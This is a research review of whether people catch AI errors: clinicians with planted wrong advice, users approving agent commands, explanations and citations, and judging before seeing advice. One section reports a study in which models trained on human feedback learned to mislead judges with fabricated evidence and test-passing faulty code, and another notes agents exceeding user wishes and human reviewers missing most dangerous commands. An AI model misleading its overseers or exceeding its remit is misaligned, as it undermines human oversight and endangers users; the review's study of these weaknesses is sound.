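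Auditing an answer key also does not address evaluation awareness. This matters less for a radiology network, which cannot recognize a test and whose errors later scans can reveal. For its patient-reply model, the hospital could write tests from its own unpublished questions, which the developer is unlikely to have used in training. After adopting the model, the hospital could have pharmacists assess a random sample of real replies. If these were worse than the test replies, the hospital would know not to rely on the tests, whatever caused the difference.

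## Whether people notice when a system is wrong

Pharmacists who read a sample of a model's replies can protect patients only if they recognise the bad ones. Researchers usually study this by planting errors in a system's output and counting how many people accept them. In the simplest experiments, reviewers must rely on their own knowledge, with no separate checking tool.

How harmful wrong advice looks depends on whether it is compared with correct advice or with no advice. Suppose a doctor diagnoses 75 of 100 cases correctly by herself, 90 with correct advice and 60 with wrong advice. With wrong advice she gets 30 fewer cases right than with correct advice, but only 15 fewer than by herself. Even if she noticed and ignored every wrong suggestion, she would still get 15 fewer right than with correct advice. Studies therefore need a comparison with unaided work to show how far wrong advice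 misleads people, and some of the best-known studies don't include one.

### Trained physicians and planted errors

Qazi and colleagues ran a trial with 44 physicians in Pakistan in the summer of 2025, which they report in *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*. All had completed 20 hours of training in using AI, including how to evaluate a model's output critically. They had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult advice from the language model GPT-4o alongside their usual references. For half the physicians, the researchers planted errors in the advice on three of the six cases. Three doctors who didn't know which advice a participant had received then scored the answers.

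Physicians given error-free advice scored 84.9% on average, compared with 73.3% for those given advice with planted errors. Their leading diagnosis was right in 90.5% and 76.1% of cases, respectively. If both groups did equally well on the three cases with correct advice, the second group must have averaged about 62% on the other three. Using the advice was optional, and about 70% of participants in each group consulted it, according to NEJM Clinician.

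Zwaan, Rodman and Shimizu replied that the trial shows the ordinary effect of bad information. A doctor would also do worse with a laboratory report containing wrong values, and nobody would call that evidence of a special bias towards laboratories. The trial's design partly supports this reply, because no group worked without advice and part of the gap may therefore come from a lack of correct advice. *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026), a review of AI in clinical reasoning, describes another experiment that supports the reply. Physicians received the same wrong advice, attributed either to an AI system or to a human expert, and it harmed their accuracy to a similar extent.

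The reply is a good objection to calling the result automation bias. But the result is still worrying for anyone who relies on human oversight, since an overseer's job is to notice bad information whatever its source. The trial also can't show whether the 20 hours of training helped. Sánchez points out that every participant had taken the course, so untrained physicians might have done worse.

### False marks and missing marks on scans

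Radiologists can check a suggestion against the image in front of them, which should make errors easier to catch. *Automation Bias in Mammography* (Dratsch, Chen and colleagues, 2023) tested this with 27 radiologists, who used a standard scale to rate how suspicious 50 mammograms looked. Each mammogram came with a rating that the radiologists believed a new AI system had produced. The first ten of these ratings were correct, which gave the radiologists reason to trust the system. Twelve of the next 40 were wrong.

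| Radiologists | Correct when the suggestion was right | Correct when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Experience helped, but even the most experienced group gave the wrong rating more than half the time when the suggestion was wrong. These figures don't predict what happens in a clinic. The AI system was fictitious, and no patient depended on the readings. Sánchez adds that 12 errors in 40 is far more than a system in clinical use would make. It is unclear which way this biases the result, because frequent errors may make readers more alert, while rare ones may catch them unprepared. The study also compares right suggestions with wrong ones, so it doesn't show how the radiologists would have done without suggestions.

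In *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography* (2025), a smaller study that does include unaided readings, nine readers examined 20 brain scans with and without an AI system's marks. On the scans where the system marked an aneurysm that wasn't there, inexperienced readers called 63% unremarkable without the marks and only 23% with them. Very experienced readers called 63% unremarkable both times, which suggests that an expert can sometimes resist a false alarm completely. Each of these percentages comes from only 30 readings.

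Readers may be misled more easily when a system fails to mark a cancer. In an eye-tracking study that Sánchez reviews, ten breast-screening readers from Britain's National Health Service examined 60 cases with and without AI prompts. When the system had missed a cancer, the readers' median detection rate fell from 71% unaided to 39% with the prompts. AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* reports that they also looked at these cancers less often and for less time. These were errors of omission, because the readers couldn't judge lesions they had hardly looked at. The size of the effect is uncertain, because the study had only ten readers and the researchers chose many cases that the system got wrong. But a lack of help from the system can't easily explain the drop, since the readers did better on these cancers with no prompts at all.

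### When people ignore good advice

Other doctors hardly use the machine's advice at all. Küper, Lodde and colleagues (2025), in *Psychological Factors Influencing Appropriate Reliance on AI-enabled Clinical Decision Support Systems*, asked 223 dermatologists to judge whether the skin lesions in 24 images were benign or malignant. The dermatologists, who had about 15 years of experience on average, marked a first answer on a sliding scale, saw an AI tool's rating and could then revise their answer. They knew the tool was right about 80% of the time, but not that the researchers had made it wrong on five of the images.

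The dermatologists corrected only 139 of the 1,384 errors on which they received right advice, a relative AI reliance of 0.10. They kept 487 of the 569 right answers on which they received wrong advice, a relative self-reliance of 0.86. Their accuracy rose from about 64% to 65%. Copying the tool every time would have given them 79%.

The two fractions add up to only 0.96, which is no better than chance. Participants gave up a wrong answer after right advice 10% of the time and a right answer after wrong advice 14% of the time. Their self-reliance looks excellent because they rarely changed their answers, whether the advice was right or wrong. They did slightly better on a finer measure, how far they moved the slider, since they moved it a little further towards right advice than towards wrong advice.

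General practitioners (GPs) looking at similar images made the opposite mistake. In *Attitudes towards Trusting Artificial Intelligence Insights*, a 2021 pilot study, 50 GPs assessed skin lesions with a fictitious tool. Correct advice raised their accuracy from 73.6% to 86.8%, but when the tool was wrong, only 10% correctly disagreed with it. GPs who knew more about dermatology were better at rejecting wrong advice. The two studies differ in too many ways to compare directly, but a plausible reading is that specialists trust their own judgment too much to benefit from a tool and generalists know too little to catch its errors. A hospital would therefore have to find out which problem its staff have before trying to correct it.

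People may also sense that something is wrong and approve it anyway. In *Clinicians’ Trust in AI-Based Clinical Recommendations Across Controlled Primary Care–Style Clinical Vignettes* (Choudhury, Shahsavar and Gurses, 2026), 68 clinicians, mostly nurses, reviewed 21 written cases with recommendations from a language model. Eleven of the recommendations were deliberately wrong. The participants could distinguish these to some extent, since they accepted them less often and reported less trust in them before learning the right answer. They still accepted 50% of the wrong recommendations, compared with 84% of the correct ones, although feedback after every case had shown them how often the system erred.

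This was an online pilot, and the researchers didn't verify that the participants were clinicians. Nurses also don't usually make diagnoses by themselves. Still, the result is further evidence that people's reported trust is a poor guide to what they approve.

Evidence from real clinics is scarcer and somewhat more reassuring. *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* (2026) reports a randomised trial in which some physicians received a chatbot's assessment of their patients. The researchers compared these physicians' notes with those of colleagues who had not, and found no detectable difference in diagnoses, tests or treatment plans. If the physicians had copied the assessments wholesale, their notes would probably have differed. But researchers can't plant dangerous errors in the care of real patients, so the trial doesn't show whether the physicians would have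 caught one.

### Approving one command after another

A doctor in these experiments judges a few dozen cases at most, while someone who supervises an AI agent may have to approve hundreds of small actions a day. Claude Code, a programming tool from Anthropic, lets a language model run commands on a user's computer, and its manual mode requires the user's permission first. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approve 97% of the permission prompts.

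That figure doesn't prove carelessness, because a perfect reviewer would approve 99.9% of commands if one in 1,000 were dangerous. Users reject 39% of the plans Claude presents for a whole piece of work, which may suggest that they read a plan more closely than a single command, though they may also reject plans for reasons of taste. About half of users have also written rules that let some commands run without a prompt, and a quarter of interactive sessions start with the permission checks turned off.

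Anthropic had a research company recruit 1,053 paid testers to measure how often people catch a dangerous command. The testers knew only that they were taking part in a coding study, and they approved or rejected a model's commands in a prepared test environment. During each session, the text of one approval prompt changed to a clearly dangerous command, which the computer would not run. Only 143 testers (13.6%) rejected it. Anthropic's automatic classifier, a model that decides whether to block a command, stopped 937 of the same 1,053 commands (89%).

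Suppose a company's agents run 100,000 commands, of which 100 are dangerous. The numbers below would change in proportion to this assumed rate of one in 1,000.

| Reviewer | Dangerous commands caught | Dangerous commands that pass |
|---|---|---|
| Testers early in a session | 17 | 83 |
| Testers on average | 14 | 86 |
| Testers after 50 or more prompts | 5 | 95 |
| Classifier | 89 | 11 |

With manual review, about 86 dangerous commands would run, each with a person's approval on record. Having a person review everything after the classifier would have helped little, because the testers rejected only six of the 116 commands that the classifier missed.

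The decline during a session fits what Mitchell and colleagues call approval fatigue. But Anthropic doesn't explain how it chose when to show the dangerous prompt, so the testers who had already answered 50 prompts may simply have been the hastiest. The testers also had nothing of their own to lose, and a programmer whose own files are at risk would probably read more carefully, though perhaps not after a hundred prompts in a day. On the other hand, the testers knew someone was evaluating them, which should have made them more careful than usual.

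Anthropic has a commercial interest in the result because it sells Claude Code. It published the comparison in the announcement that made the classifier the default, along with a claim that business customers who use it complete about 25% more code changes. The comparison also omits how often the testers and the classifier stopped safe commands, which matters because a classifier that blocked everything would have caught all 1,053 dangerous ones. Anthropic's earlier post, *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, reports that the version of the classifier it describes blocked 0.4% of ordinary commands. At that rate, it would block about 400 of the invented company's 99,900 safe commands. That version also missed 17% of 52 real actions in which Claude had gone beyond what the user wanted.

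Anthropic examined sessions from real use that its safety systems had flagged. It found serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly asked for in 6.3% of the manually approved sessions and 2.4% of those with the classifier. This is weaker evidence than the experiment, because users chose their own mode and a model graded the harm.

The gap in the experiment is so large that these weaknesses are unlikely to explain all of it. The evidence is strong that people who approve a long stream of routine commands miss most of the dangerous ones, but weaker on how much better the classifier is. The experiment also provides little evidence about careful review of a few important decisions. The earlier post describes the classifier as "arguably a regression" for someone who checks every action carefully, and Anthropic still advises users to personally review high-stakes changes to live systems.

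### Answers trained to win approval

In most of these experiments, researchers planted the errors. A model trained on human approval might learn to make errors that people find especially hard to see. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) tested this for reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which a model learns to produce outputs that score well on a stand-in for people's judgements.

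Researchers trained small language models on two tasks. In one, the model answered a question about a long passage and argued for its answer, and in the other it wrote a program. People then judged outputs from before and after the training, with three minutes for each answer and ten for each program. The table shows the share of wrong outputs that people approved.

| Task and source of reward | Before training | After training |
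|---|---|---|
| Questions, with a reward model for this task | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Questions, with a general reward model | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Programs, rewarded for passing two simple tests | 29.6% | 47.9% |

The training barely improved the outputs, but it made people worse at judging them. People spent at least as much time on the trained models' outputs, so they were not taking less care. The trained models invented more convincing evidence for wrong answers and contradicted themselves less. Their faulty programs were harder to read, yet often passed every test people thought to write.

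Later work casts serious doubt on whether ordinary training produces this effect. Chandna, Fluri and Carroll, in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* (2026), examined the original study's code and found that it drastically shortened the passages. In about 86% to 88% of cases, the model was given too little of the passage to answer the question. The reward model was given none of it, so it could reward arguments only for sounding right, which can teach a model to be persuasive but not correct.

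Chandna and colleagues then repeated the training with the general reward model. They used a newer language model, let it reason before answering and gave both models the full passage. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72%, and they no longer saw the reward rise at the expense of accuracy. When they cut the passages again but kept the newer model, accuracy stayed close to chance but didn't fall as the reward rose. The original result therefore seems to depend on details of the set-up. They didn't repeat the study with human judges or retrain the programming model, although they found that about 30% of the programming problems had also lost part of their text.

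The original researchers replied in *Do language models really learn to mislead humans via RLHF*, another version of the critique. They stand by their claim, arguing that developers with less computing power often have to shorten texts and that real judges don't have time to check long documents. The second point is fair, since a pharmacist with three minutes can't look up every source. But it doesn't explain why the model that wrote the answers should also lack the passage, and they had presented their training as standard practice.

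The critique weakens the claim about training much more than the finding about people. Whatever produced the wrong answers, human judges approved more of them when the arguments were consistent and the evidence looked real. Chandna and colleagues still accept that training on human feedback gives models an incentive to mislead, and say that this has already happened in products trained on users' reactions. The models in the experiment had about seven billion weights and are now very old, so current ones can probably argue more skilfully for a wrong answer if training ever rewards them for it.

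### Noticing after months with a tool

Using a tool for months may also change what a person can notice without it. Budzyń and colleagues published the best-known evidence in 2025, using data from four colonoscopy centres in Poland. In a colonoscopy, a doctor uses a camera to check the bowel for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. The centres began to use an AI system that marks possible growths on the screen, but doctors still did some procedures without it.

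The researchers looked only at procedures without AI. Doctors found at least one adenoma in 226 of 795 procedures (28.4%) in the three months before the system arrived, and in 145 of 648 (22.4%) in the three months after. The 95% confidence interval for the drop is 1.6 to 10.5 percentage points. Each of the 19 doctors had performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies, according to Ynetnews' *AI use in colonoscopies may erode doctors’ tumor detection skills, study finds*. Two of the researchers told GI & Hepatology News, in an article carried by The Hospitalist, that the drop appeared in several centres and among most of the doctors. This makes it less likely that one unusual clinic caused it.

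However, the study didn't randomly assign doctors to work with or without the system, so the decline may reflect differences between the patients in the two periods or other changes at the centres. According to HMP Global Learning Network, the decline remained after statistical adjustment for factors including patients' age and sex, but adjustment can't account for unrecorded differences. Scimex adds that the result may not apply to less experienced doctors. Sánchez, who found no other direct evidence of lost skill in his search, treats the study as an early signal and notes that it doesn't show whether any loss lasts.

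It also doesn't show whether the doctors became less skilled, as Bainbridge predicted for operators of automated plants, or searched less hard because they had grown used to the marks. Their effort might recover within days if the system broke down, but a lost skill would take practice to rebuild.

Patients may still be better off with the tool. In a randomised trial of 685 patients that Sánchez describes, a similar system raised the detection rate from 40.4% to 54.8%. A decline in unaided detection would harm patients when the system is unavailable or fails to mark a growth. The Polish researchers could detect the decline only because the centres still did some procedures without AI, so a hospital that always uses its system would have no record of unaided detection to check.

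## Whether checking tools are trusted too readily

Most of the people in those experiments had to catch errors using only their own knowledge. A hospital could give its staff a checking tool, such as a heat map that explains a diagnosis, a list of cited sources or a warning light. The tool protects patients if it helps staff tell wrong outputs from right ones. If it only makes every output more convincing, staff may trust the tool as passively as they trusted the model.

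Average accuracy can rise even when a checking tool leads people to accept more wrong outputs. Suppose a doctor reviews 100 outputs, of which 80 are right. Without a tool, she accepts 60 of the right outputs and 10 of the wrong ones. She makes 70 correct decisions, counting the 10 wrong outputs she rejects. With a tool, she accepts 72 of the right outputs and 15 of the wrong ones. She makes 77 correct decisions, but rejects only 5 wrong outputs.

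### Explanations that make advice more convincing

Data scientists build models, so they ought to be hard to mislead about them. In 2020, Harmanpreet Kaur and colleagues observed 11 data scientists using two popular interpretability tools, then surveyed 197. One tool builds a model as a sum of curves, one for each feature, so that a user can see how the prediction changes with a single feature, such as age. The other, SHAP, divides an existing model's prediction into contributions from each feature.

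The models used census data to predict who earned more than $50,000 a year, and the researchers had planted common faults in the data. For one fault, they replaced some high earners' ages with the average, 38, as might happen when missing values are handled carelessly. This produced a sharp spike at 38 in the graph for age. A careful reader would ask why people of exactly that age should earn more. Few participants could describe the tools' graphs accurately, but many trusted them, and some used them to explain away suspicious results. The task was artificial because participants had not collected the data themselves, but a data scientist who takes over a colleague's model is in much the same position.

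In 2021, Gagan Bansal and colleagues tested how explanations of a model's advice affected members of the public, who judged whether reviews were positive and answered questions from a law school admission test. The model was about as accurate as the participants, which left room for each to correct the other's mistakes. The model's advice improved people's results, but adding explanations did not improve them further. The explanations made people more likely to accept the advice whether it was right or wrong, much like the tool in the doctor's example.

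In 2023, Sarah Jabbour and colleagues tested whether explanations help clinicians notice that a model is biased. They asked 457 clinicians at US hospitals to diagnose patients with acute respiratory failure from written cases and chest X-rays. Without a model, the clinicians were right 73.0% of the time.

| What the clinicians saw | Change in accuracy, in percentage points |
|---|---|
| Ordinary model | +2.9 |
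| Ordinary model with heat maps | +4.4 |
| Biased model | −11.3 |
| Biased model with heat maps | −9.1 |

One biased model diagnosed pneumonia in patients aged 80 or over. Its heat maps highlighted parts of the X-ray that were irrelevant to pneumonia. This should have warned the clinicians, but they did almost as badly with the maps as without them, and the small improvement could easily be due to chance. Unlike Bansal's explanations, these heat maps therefore didn't make people more gullible, but they didn't help them notice the bias either.

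Later studies suggest that the form of an explanation matters. Helena Vasconcelos and colleagues reported in 2023 that people relied less on a model's wrong solutions to difficult mazes when the explanation made a solution much easier to check. *LLM Reasoning Format Shapes Radiology Accuracy* describes a 2026 experiment by Spitzer and colleagues in which radiologists relied on a language model more appropriately when it set out its reasoning step by step. A list of possible diagnoses, a familiar format in medicine, made them more likely to follow wrong suggestions. A plausible reason is that step-by-step reasoning gives a radiologist more claims to check against the image than a list does.

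Explanations do not consistently reduce automation bias and sometimes increase trust in wrong recommendations, according to the review *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*.

### Citations that seem to support a wrong answer

Cited sources look like a better check, because the reader can compare the model's answer with a text that the model didn't write. Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026), in *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, tested this with CORA, a system they built for dermatology. It searches clinical guidelines and a textbook, and a language model then answers the question from the passages found. Forty-six physicians from 21 countries each worked through 16 multiple-choice questions in three steps:

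1. They answered the question alone.
2. They saw CORA's answer with the passages it cited, and judged whether each passage supported that answer.
3. They kept their own answer or changed it.

The physicians' accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. They corrected 110 of the 736 answers and changed 23 from right to wrong, for a net gain of 87 answers, or 11.8 percentage points. Only one physician did worse with CORA than without it.

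Chanda and colleagues then looked at the answers where either the physician or CORA was right at first, but not both. They used the two fractions that Schemmer and colleagues proposed, relative AI reliance and relative self-reliance. Both came to about 0.64, which is much better than the dermatologists with the image tool managed in Küper and colleagues' experiment. But the averages concealed a large difference:

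| Did any citation seem to support CORA's answer? | Changed a wrong answer to CORA's right one | Kept a right answer against CORA's wrong one |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | 93 of 121 (77%) | 8 of 23 (35%) |
| No | 17 of 50 (34%) | 23 of 25 (92%) |

When a citation seemed supportive, the physicians switched from a wrong answer to CORA's right one 77% of the time, and from a right answer to CORA's wrong one 65% of the time. Without apparent support, they rejected nearly all the bad advice but also two-thirds of the good advice.

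It was reasonable to rely on apparent support. CORA's answer was right 92.9% of the time when most of the physicians who rated the question saw support for it, and 65.8% of the time otherwise. But a passage can be about the right subject without settling the question. Suppose the question is which acne drug is safe in pregnancy, and the tool cites a passage saying that the drug it chose works well against acne. A physician may recognise the drug and the disease and conclude that the source supports the answer, although the passage doesn't mention pregnancy.

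The physicians read and judged the passages, so this isn't quite passive trust. In some ways they were more careful than they would be in a clinic, since the software made them rate every passage before revising an answer and highlighted the relevant sentences. But the invitation had not warned them that some of CORA's answers would be wrong, and the researchers hid the sources' titles, so the physicians couldn't consider a source's authority.

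The published counts also imply that CORA was right on 644 of the 736 answers, or 87.5%. The physicians would have done better by always copying it. The physician and CORA were both wrong at first on 44 answers, and none of those ended up right. The passages apparently helped physicians decide whether to accept CORA's answer, but not to find a correct answer that CORA had missed. An overseer who only accepts or rejects a tool's answers can't correct the errors they share.

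The most worrying figure, 8 of 23, comes from very few cases. Its 95% confidence interval runs from 17% to 53%, while the interval for the cases without apparent support runs from 79% to 100%. The two intervals don't overlap, so chance alone is unlikely to explain the difference.

It is less certain that the citations caused it. The researchers didn't randomise how well a citation supported an answer, and the physicians rated the support after they had seen CORA's answer. A physician who doubted her own answer might have been more willing both to see support in a passage and to change her mind. Questions where a passage seems to support the wrong answer may also be harder. Chanda and colleagues propose an experiment that would settle this, in which researchers pair right and wrong answers with passages that prove them, only match the topic or contradict them, or with no passages. Their own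 study had no group without citations, so it also can't show how much of the improvement came from the citations and how much from a second look at the question.

### Evidence with and without a verdict

The fact-checking experiments by Jain and colleagues do include such comparisons. The researchers gave different parts of their assistant's output to separate groups of about 72 people and compared each group with a group that had no help. The results below are for the 280 sentences for which the assistant's confidence was lowest.

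| What people saw | When the assistant's verdict was right | When it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Search results only | no clear change | no clear change |
| Search results and quotations | more accurate | no clear change |
| Verdict only | more accurate | no clear change |
| Verdict and confidence score | more accurate | less accurate |
| Quotations, reasoning and verdict | more accurate | less accurate |
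| Two opposing analyses | no clear change | no clear change |

With search results and quotations alone, accuracy rose from 71.3% to 79.3% on sentences where the assistant's verdict would have been right, and went from 61.5% to 64.0% where it would have been wrong. The full analysis with a verdict raised accuracy more, to as much as 86%, when the verdict was right, but people did worse when it was wrong.

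People who saw the confidence scores still followed the verdicts too often, even though the scores on these sentences were never above 62% and the researchers had warned them in several places that the assistant could be wrong. The difference between a verdict alone and a verdict with a score is less certain than it looks in the table, because the harm from a verdict alone narrowly missed statistical significance. There is stronger evidence that people rely too much on a verdict that comes with quotations and reasoning.

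This may explain why citations misled Chanda's physicians but quotations didn't mislead these raters. The physicians saw an answer and its sources together, so they could check whether the sources fitted the answer. The raters who saw quotations without a verdict had to work out an answer from them. Another possible reason, which Jain and colleagues mention, is that the quotations were sound even where the assistant drew the wrong conclusion from them. If so, people might have done worse with misleading quotations, even without a verdict.

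The benefit also disappeared with practice. By a later round, the raters' unassisted accuracy on the full set of sentences had risen from 75.1% to 82.7%. Quotations no longer helped them on the difficult sentences, and the full output with verdict and confidence made them less accurate than they were alone. A hospital that tested a tool on new staff could therefore find a year later that the tool was making the same staff less accurate.

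Offering more than one answer might make people less attached to the first. Xu and colleagues tested this on 122 questions that a model was unsure about. People saw the model's two most likely answers, each with a short explanation. Their accuracy rose from 28.4% to 38.3%, about the same as the model's own 37.7%. About two-thirds of the improvement came from questions where the model's preferred answer was right, although these were little more than a third of the total. Accuracy rose by 17.4 percentage points on those questions and by 5.3 points on questions where the preferred answer was wrong, and the smaller increase could have been due to chance.

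Xu and colleagues interpret this as overreliance, but people did no worse on the second group of questions than they had without help. The result provides no clear evidence that two suggestions help people correct the model. The researchers also noticed that people tended to settle on the first suggestion and discount the second, even when the second was right. Experts may be better at choosing between two answers.

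Another tool in the same study divided each question into smaller ones and sent people those on which the model had low confidence. This helped with some long documents but not at all with questions about whether an AI system was being deceptive. In one conversation about gardening, the tool produced questions about the gardening advice but none about whether the system was behaving suspiciously. A person who carefully answered them all would still not have considered that possibility. Overseers can therefore rely too readily on a tool's choice of what to check, as well as on the information it provides.

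### Research that makes people surer of a wrong answer

People might catch more errors if they had more time and could look things up. In *Confirmation bias*, Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025) gave each of 106 freelancers 48 two-choice questions on contract law, evidence law, surgery and the invented language Lojban. The freelancers knew that GPT-4 was usually but not always right. For each question, they read its answer and the argument for it, then spent about 20 minutes researching online, for a total of about 16 hours per person.

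Half of the freelancers also received a list of questions, written by the same model, that they could research to check its argument. Experts confirmed that wherever the model was wrong, at least one question was likely to lead towards the right answer. Yet the freelancers with the list were no more accurate. They were right 73% of the time and the others 74%, a difference that could be due to chance. Copying the model's answers would have made them right 75% of the time.

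Both groups became more confident in the model's answers after their research, even when the answers were wrong. Confirmation bias, the tendency to favour information that fits what one already believes, would produce this result. The increased confidence can also look like progress. Suppose a reviewer gives each of the model's answers a 70% chance of being right before her research and a 90% chance afterwards. Because the model is right on three-quarters of the questions, the average probability she gives to the correct answer rises from 60% to 70%. But she still gets the same quarter of the questions wrong, and is now much more confident in those wrong answers.

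In an earlier experiment in the same paper, Recchia and colleagues tested a possible remedy. They asked 192 people to answer four questions each after chatting with GPT-3.5, an older model that had answered three of the four correctly when asked directly. Half of the participants first read the model's arguments for both possible answers. This group moved less towards the model's original answer and was more accurate when that answer was wrong. But its overall accuracy was 73%, not significantly better than the other group's 69%. The researchers hadn't planned the comparison for wrong answers in advance, so that result needs repeating before anyone relies on it.

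In 72 conversations, the participant reached the right answer even though the model's original answer was wrong. In 40 of these, the participant had drawn out contradictions, pieced together the answer from several replies, or both. In another 20, the model had argued for the right answer during the conversation. Recchia and colleagues warn that looking for contradictions may stop working with a model whose mistakes are consistent with one another. The models they used are now very old, so that warning probably matters more than the exact percentages.

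They also reanalysed a well-known 2022 experiment by Samuel Bowman and colleagues, in which people working with an unreliable model did better than either did alone. On questions of factual knowledge, people who exchanged more than one message with the model were less likely to be right. Recchia and colleagues suspect that many participants gave their own answer when they knew it and otherwise accepted the model's. This is a sensible way to score well, but it involves little checking, and it will help less as models come to know nearly everything their overseers know.

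### A light that warns of doubtful advice

The best evidence that a checking tool can make people more critical comes from a second trial by the team that ran the Pakistani trial of planted errors. Qazi, Ali and colleagues posted the results in June 2026 as *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*. Seventy-two physicians with training in AI diagnosed six written cases and could consult advice from ChatGPT-5.1. The researchers had planted serious errors in the advice for three cases.

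Half of the physicians also saw a traffic light beside each piece of advice, along with a numerical rating and a reminder of how accurate ChatGPT is on standard medical questions. Reviewers scored the physicians' reasoning without knowing who had seen the light. Physicians who had seen it scored 7.6 percentage points higher (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9).

According to the trial's registration, reproduced on ClinicalTrials.Veeva, three language models were each to rate their confidence in the advice, and the software was to set the light's colour from the average rating. The light would be red if the average was below ChatGPT's usual accuracy, orange if it was higher but below 100%, and green only at 100%. If ChatGPT's usual accuracy were 90% and the models gave ratings of 95%, 92% and 71%, the average would be 86% and the light would be red, even though only one rating was below 90%.

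This is encouraging, because physicians reasoned better with the light in a randomised trial. But they received the light and the reminder together, so nobody can tell how much each contributed. The score also covers all of a physician's reasoning, including the alternatives considered and the next steps proposed, so a gain of 7.6 points doesn't mean that physicians caught 7.6% more of the errors.

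The trial also does not show what happens when the light is wrong. Suppose a doctor catches 40 out of 100 wrong recommendations without a light. With the light, she catches 70% of those marked red but only 10% of the rest, because seeing no red light reassures her.

| Wrong recommendations marked red | Wrong recommendations she catches |
|---|---|
| 80 of 100 | 58 |
| 50 of 100 | 40 |
| 30 of 100 | 28 |

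In this invented example, the light helps only if it turns red for more than half of the wrong recommendations. Even the best light in the table leaves patients worse off in the cases it misses, because the doctor catches two of those 20 errors instead of the eight or so she would have caught without a light.

According to the registration, the researchers planned to compare the light's effect across its colours, which could give some idea of how physicians respond to false reassurance. But the plan had only two groups, one with the light and the reminder and one with neither, so the researchers did not randomly assign wrong lights. Any wrong lights would have arisen by accident, in at most a few of the six cases. The trial's abstract gives only the difference in overall scores, which doesn't show how physicians responded to false reassurance.

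The light may well also do worse in ordinary use. The registration lists three models as raters, and one of them, GPT-5.1, also wrote the advice. It may easily spot an error that researchers have planted, but it may well rate its own mistakes highly. The other two models may share those mistakes, as models often do. A trial with GPT-5.1's natural errors would be fairer, although the researchers would need far more than six cases to collect enough of them.

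### Which features of a tool predict overreliance

The clearest predictor of overreliance is a verdict presented with material that appears to justify it. Jain and colleagues found that quotations were harmless alone but produced overreliance when a verdict was added, and the pattern among Chanda's physicians fits this. The supporting material doesn't have to be good. Chanda and colleagues cite a study in which citations raised people's stated trust in a model's answers even when the researchers had chosen the citations at random.

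People also defer more when the output is harder to check independently, according to *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*. This fits the maze experiment, in which people followed fewer wrong solutions when an explanation made checking easy. People are therefore likely to rely too much on a tool in the tasks where they most need one, such as reviewing a contract several thousand pages long.

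Columbia DBMI's *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient* describes a study in which both physicians and laypeople deferred more to a language model if they saw its recommendation before forming their own judgement. The physicians deferred especially strongly when an explanation came first. However, the physicians in Chanda's study answered before they saw CORA's answer, and many still gave up a right answer when a citation seemed to support a wrong one. Answering first may therefore reduce this deference without eliminating it.

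General warnings seem to offer little protection. Jain's raters had read several, and Recchia's freelancers knew that the model was sometimes wrong. Neither study compared people who had received a warning with people who hadn't, so the warnings may have done some good. But a warning that applies equally to every output doesn't help an overseer decide which one to doubt. The traffic light is meant to identify doubtful outputs, which may be why it helped.

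Developers rarely collect the evidence needed to tell whether people trust a tool too readily. Chanda and colleagues cite a review of 519 studies of language models in healthcare, more than 95% of which used accuracy as their main measure. The needed evidence comes from cases where the tool is wrong and the person would have been right, and these become rarer as tools improve. Only 48 of the 736 decisions in Chanda's study were such cases. A hospital relying on natural errors would need about ten times as many decisions to collect 480, so it would probably have to plant some errors in the tool's output, in a test where no patient could be harmed.

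## Which arrangements keep overseers active

If a hospital finds that its radiologists approve wrong outputs, it can change how they work before it replaces the tool. For example, it can hide the tool's answer until the radiologist has recorded her own. She can then compare the two, and she has looked at the whole scan instead of only the part the tool highlights.

### Judging before seeing the answer

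*To Trust or to Think* (Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos, 2021) tested this idea with 199 people recruited online. Participants looked at photographs of meals and replaced the ingredient highest in carbohydrates with a similar-tasting one. A simulated AI identified the right ingredient to remove 75% of the time. Some people saw its suggestion and an explanation immediately. Others saw them only after making their own decision, waiting 30 seconds or clicking a button. These three "cognitive forcing" designs worked about equally well, so the table combines them.

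| | No AI | Suggestion shown immediately | Cognitive forcing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chose the right ingredient to remove, all questions | 42% | 56% | 57% |
| Chose the right one when the AI was wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |
| Followed the AI when it was wrong | n/a | 64% | 48% |

Forcing people to think reduced overreliance, but people without any AI still did much better on the questions the AI got wrong. Overall accuracy hardly changed, so the people who were forced to think must have done slightly worse when the AI was right. The published averages imply that they chose the right ingredient about 67% of the time in those cases, compared with 72% for people who saw the AI's suggestion immediately.

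Users rated the forcing designs as more complex. They also trusted them slightly less and were slightly less keen to use them, although both of these differences could be due to chance. Higher ratings for trust and preference were associated with worse performance when the AI was wrong, so a supplier that chose its design based on customer satisfaction might remove the safeguard.

Yan (2026) found a similar benefit in a randomised experiment using a task closer to professional work, reported in *Independent judgment before viewing generative AI recommendations reduces susceptibility to misleading advice*. Trainee teachers at a Chinese university chose a teaching plan and a reason for it in 12 classroom scenarios. In one, a student rarely spoke in class but took notes and finished the work. The misleading recommendation was to call on students at random, on the grounds that the student's silence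 showed a lack of engagement.

Half of the recommendations were misleading. In those cases, trainees who judged first chose both the right plan and the right reason 53.5% of the time, compared with 37.3% for those who saw the recommendation first. They copied the whole misleading recommendation 25.8% of the time, compared with 46.8% for the other group. When the recommendation was good, trainees who judged first scored 65.2% and the others scored 66.2%, though the experiment was too small to rule out a modest loss from judging first.

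Trainees who saw the recommendation first also received a prompt to reread the scenario and spent somewhat longer on the task, but they still did worse. Extra time and a reminder are therefore unlikely to explain the benefit of judging first. However, Yan used fixed recommendations, and teachers would soon stop trusting a real system that misled them half the time.

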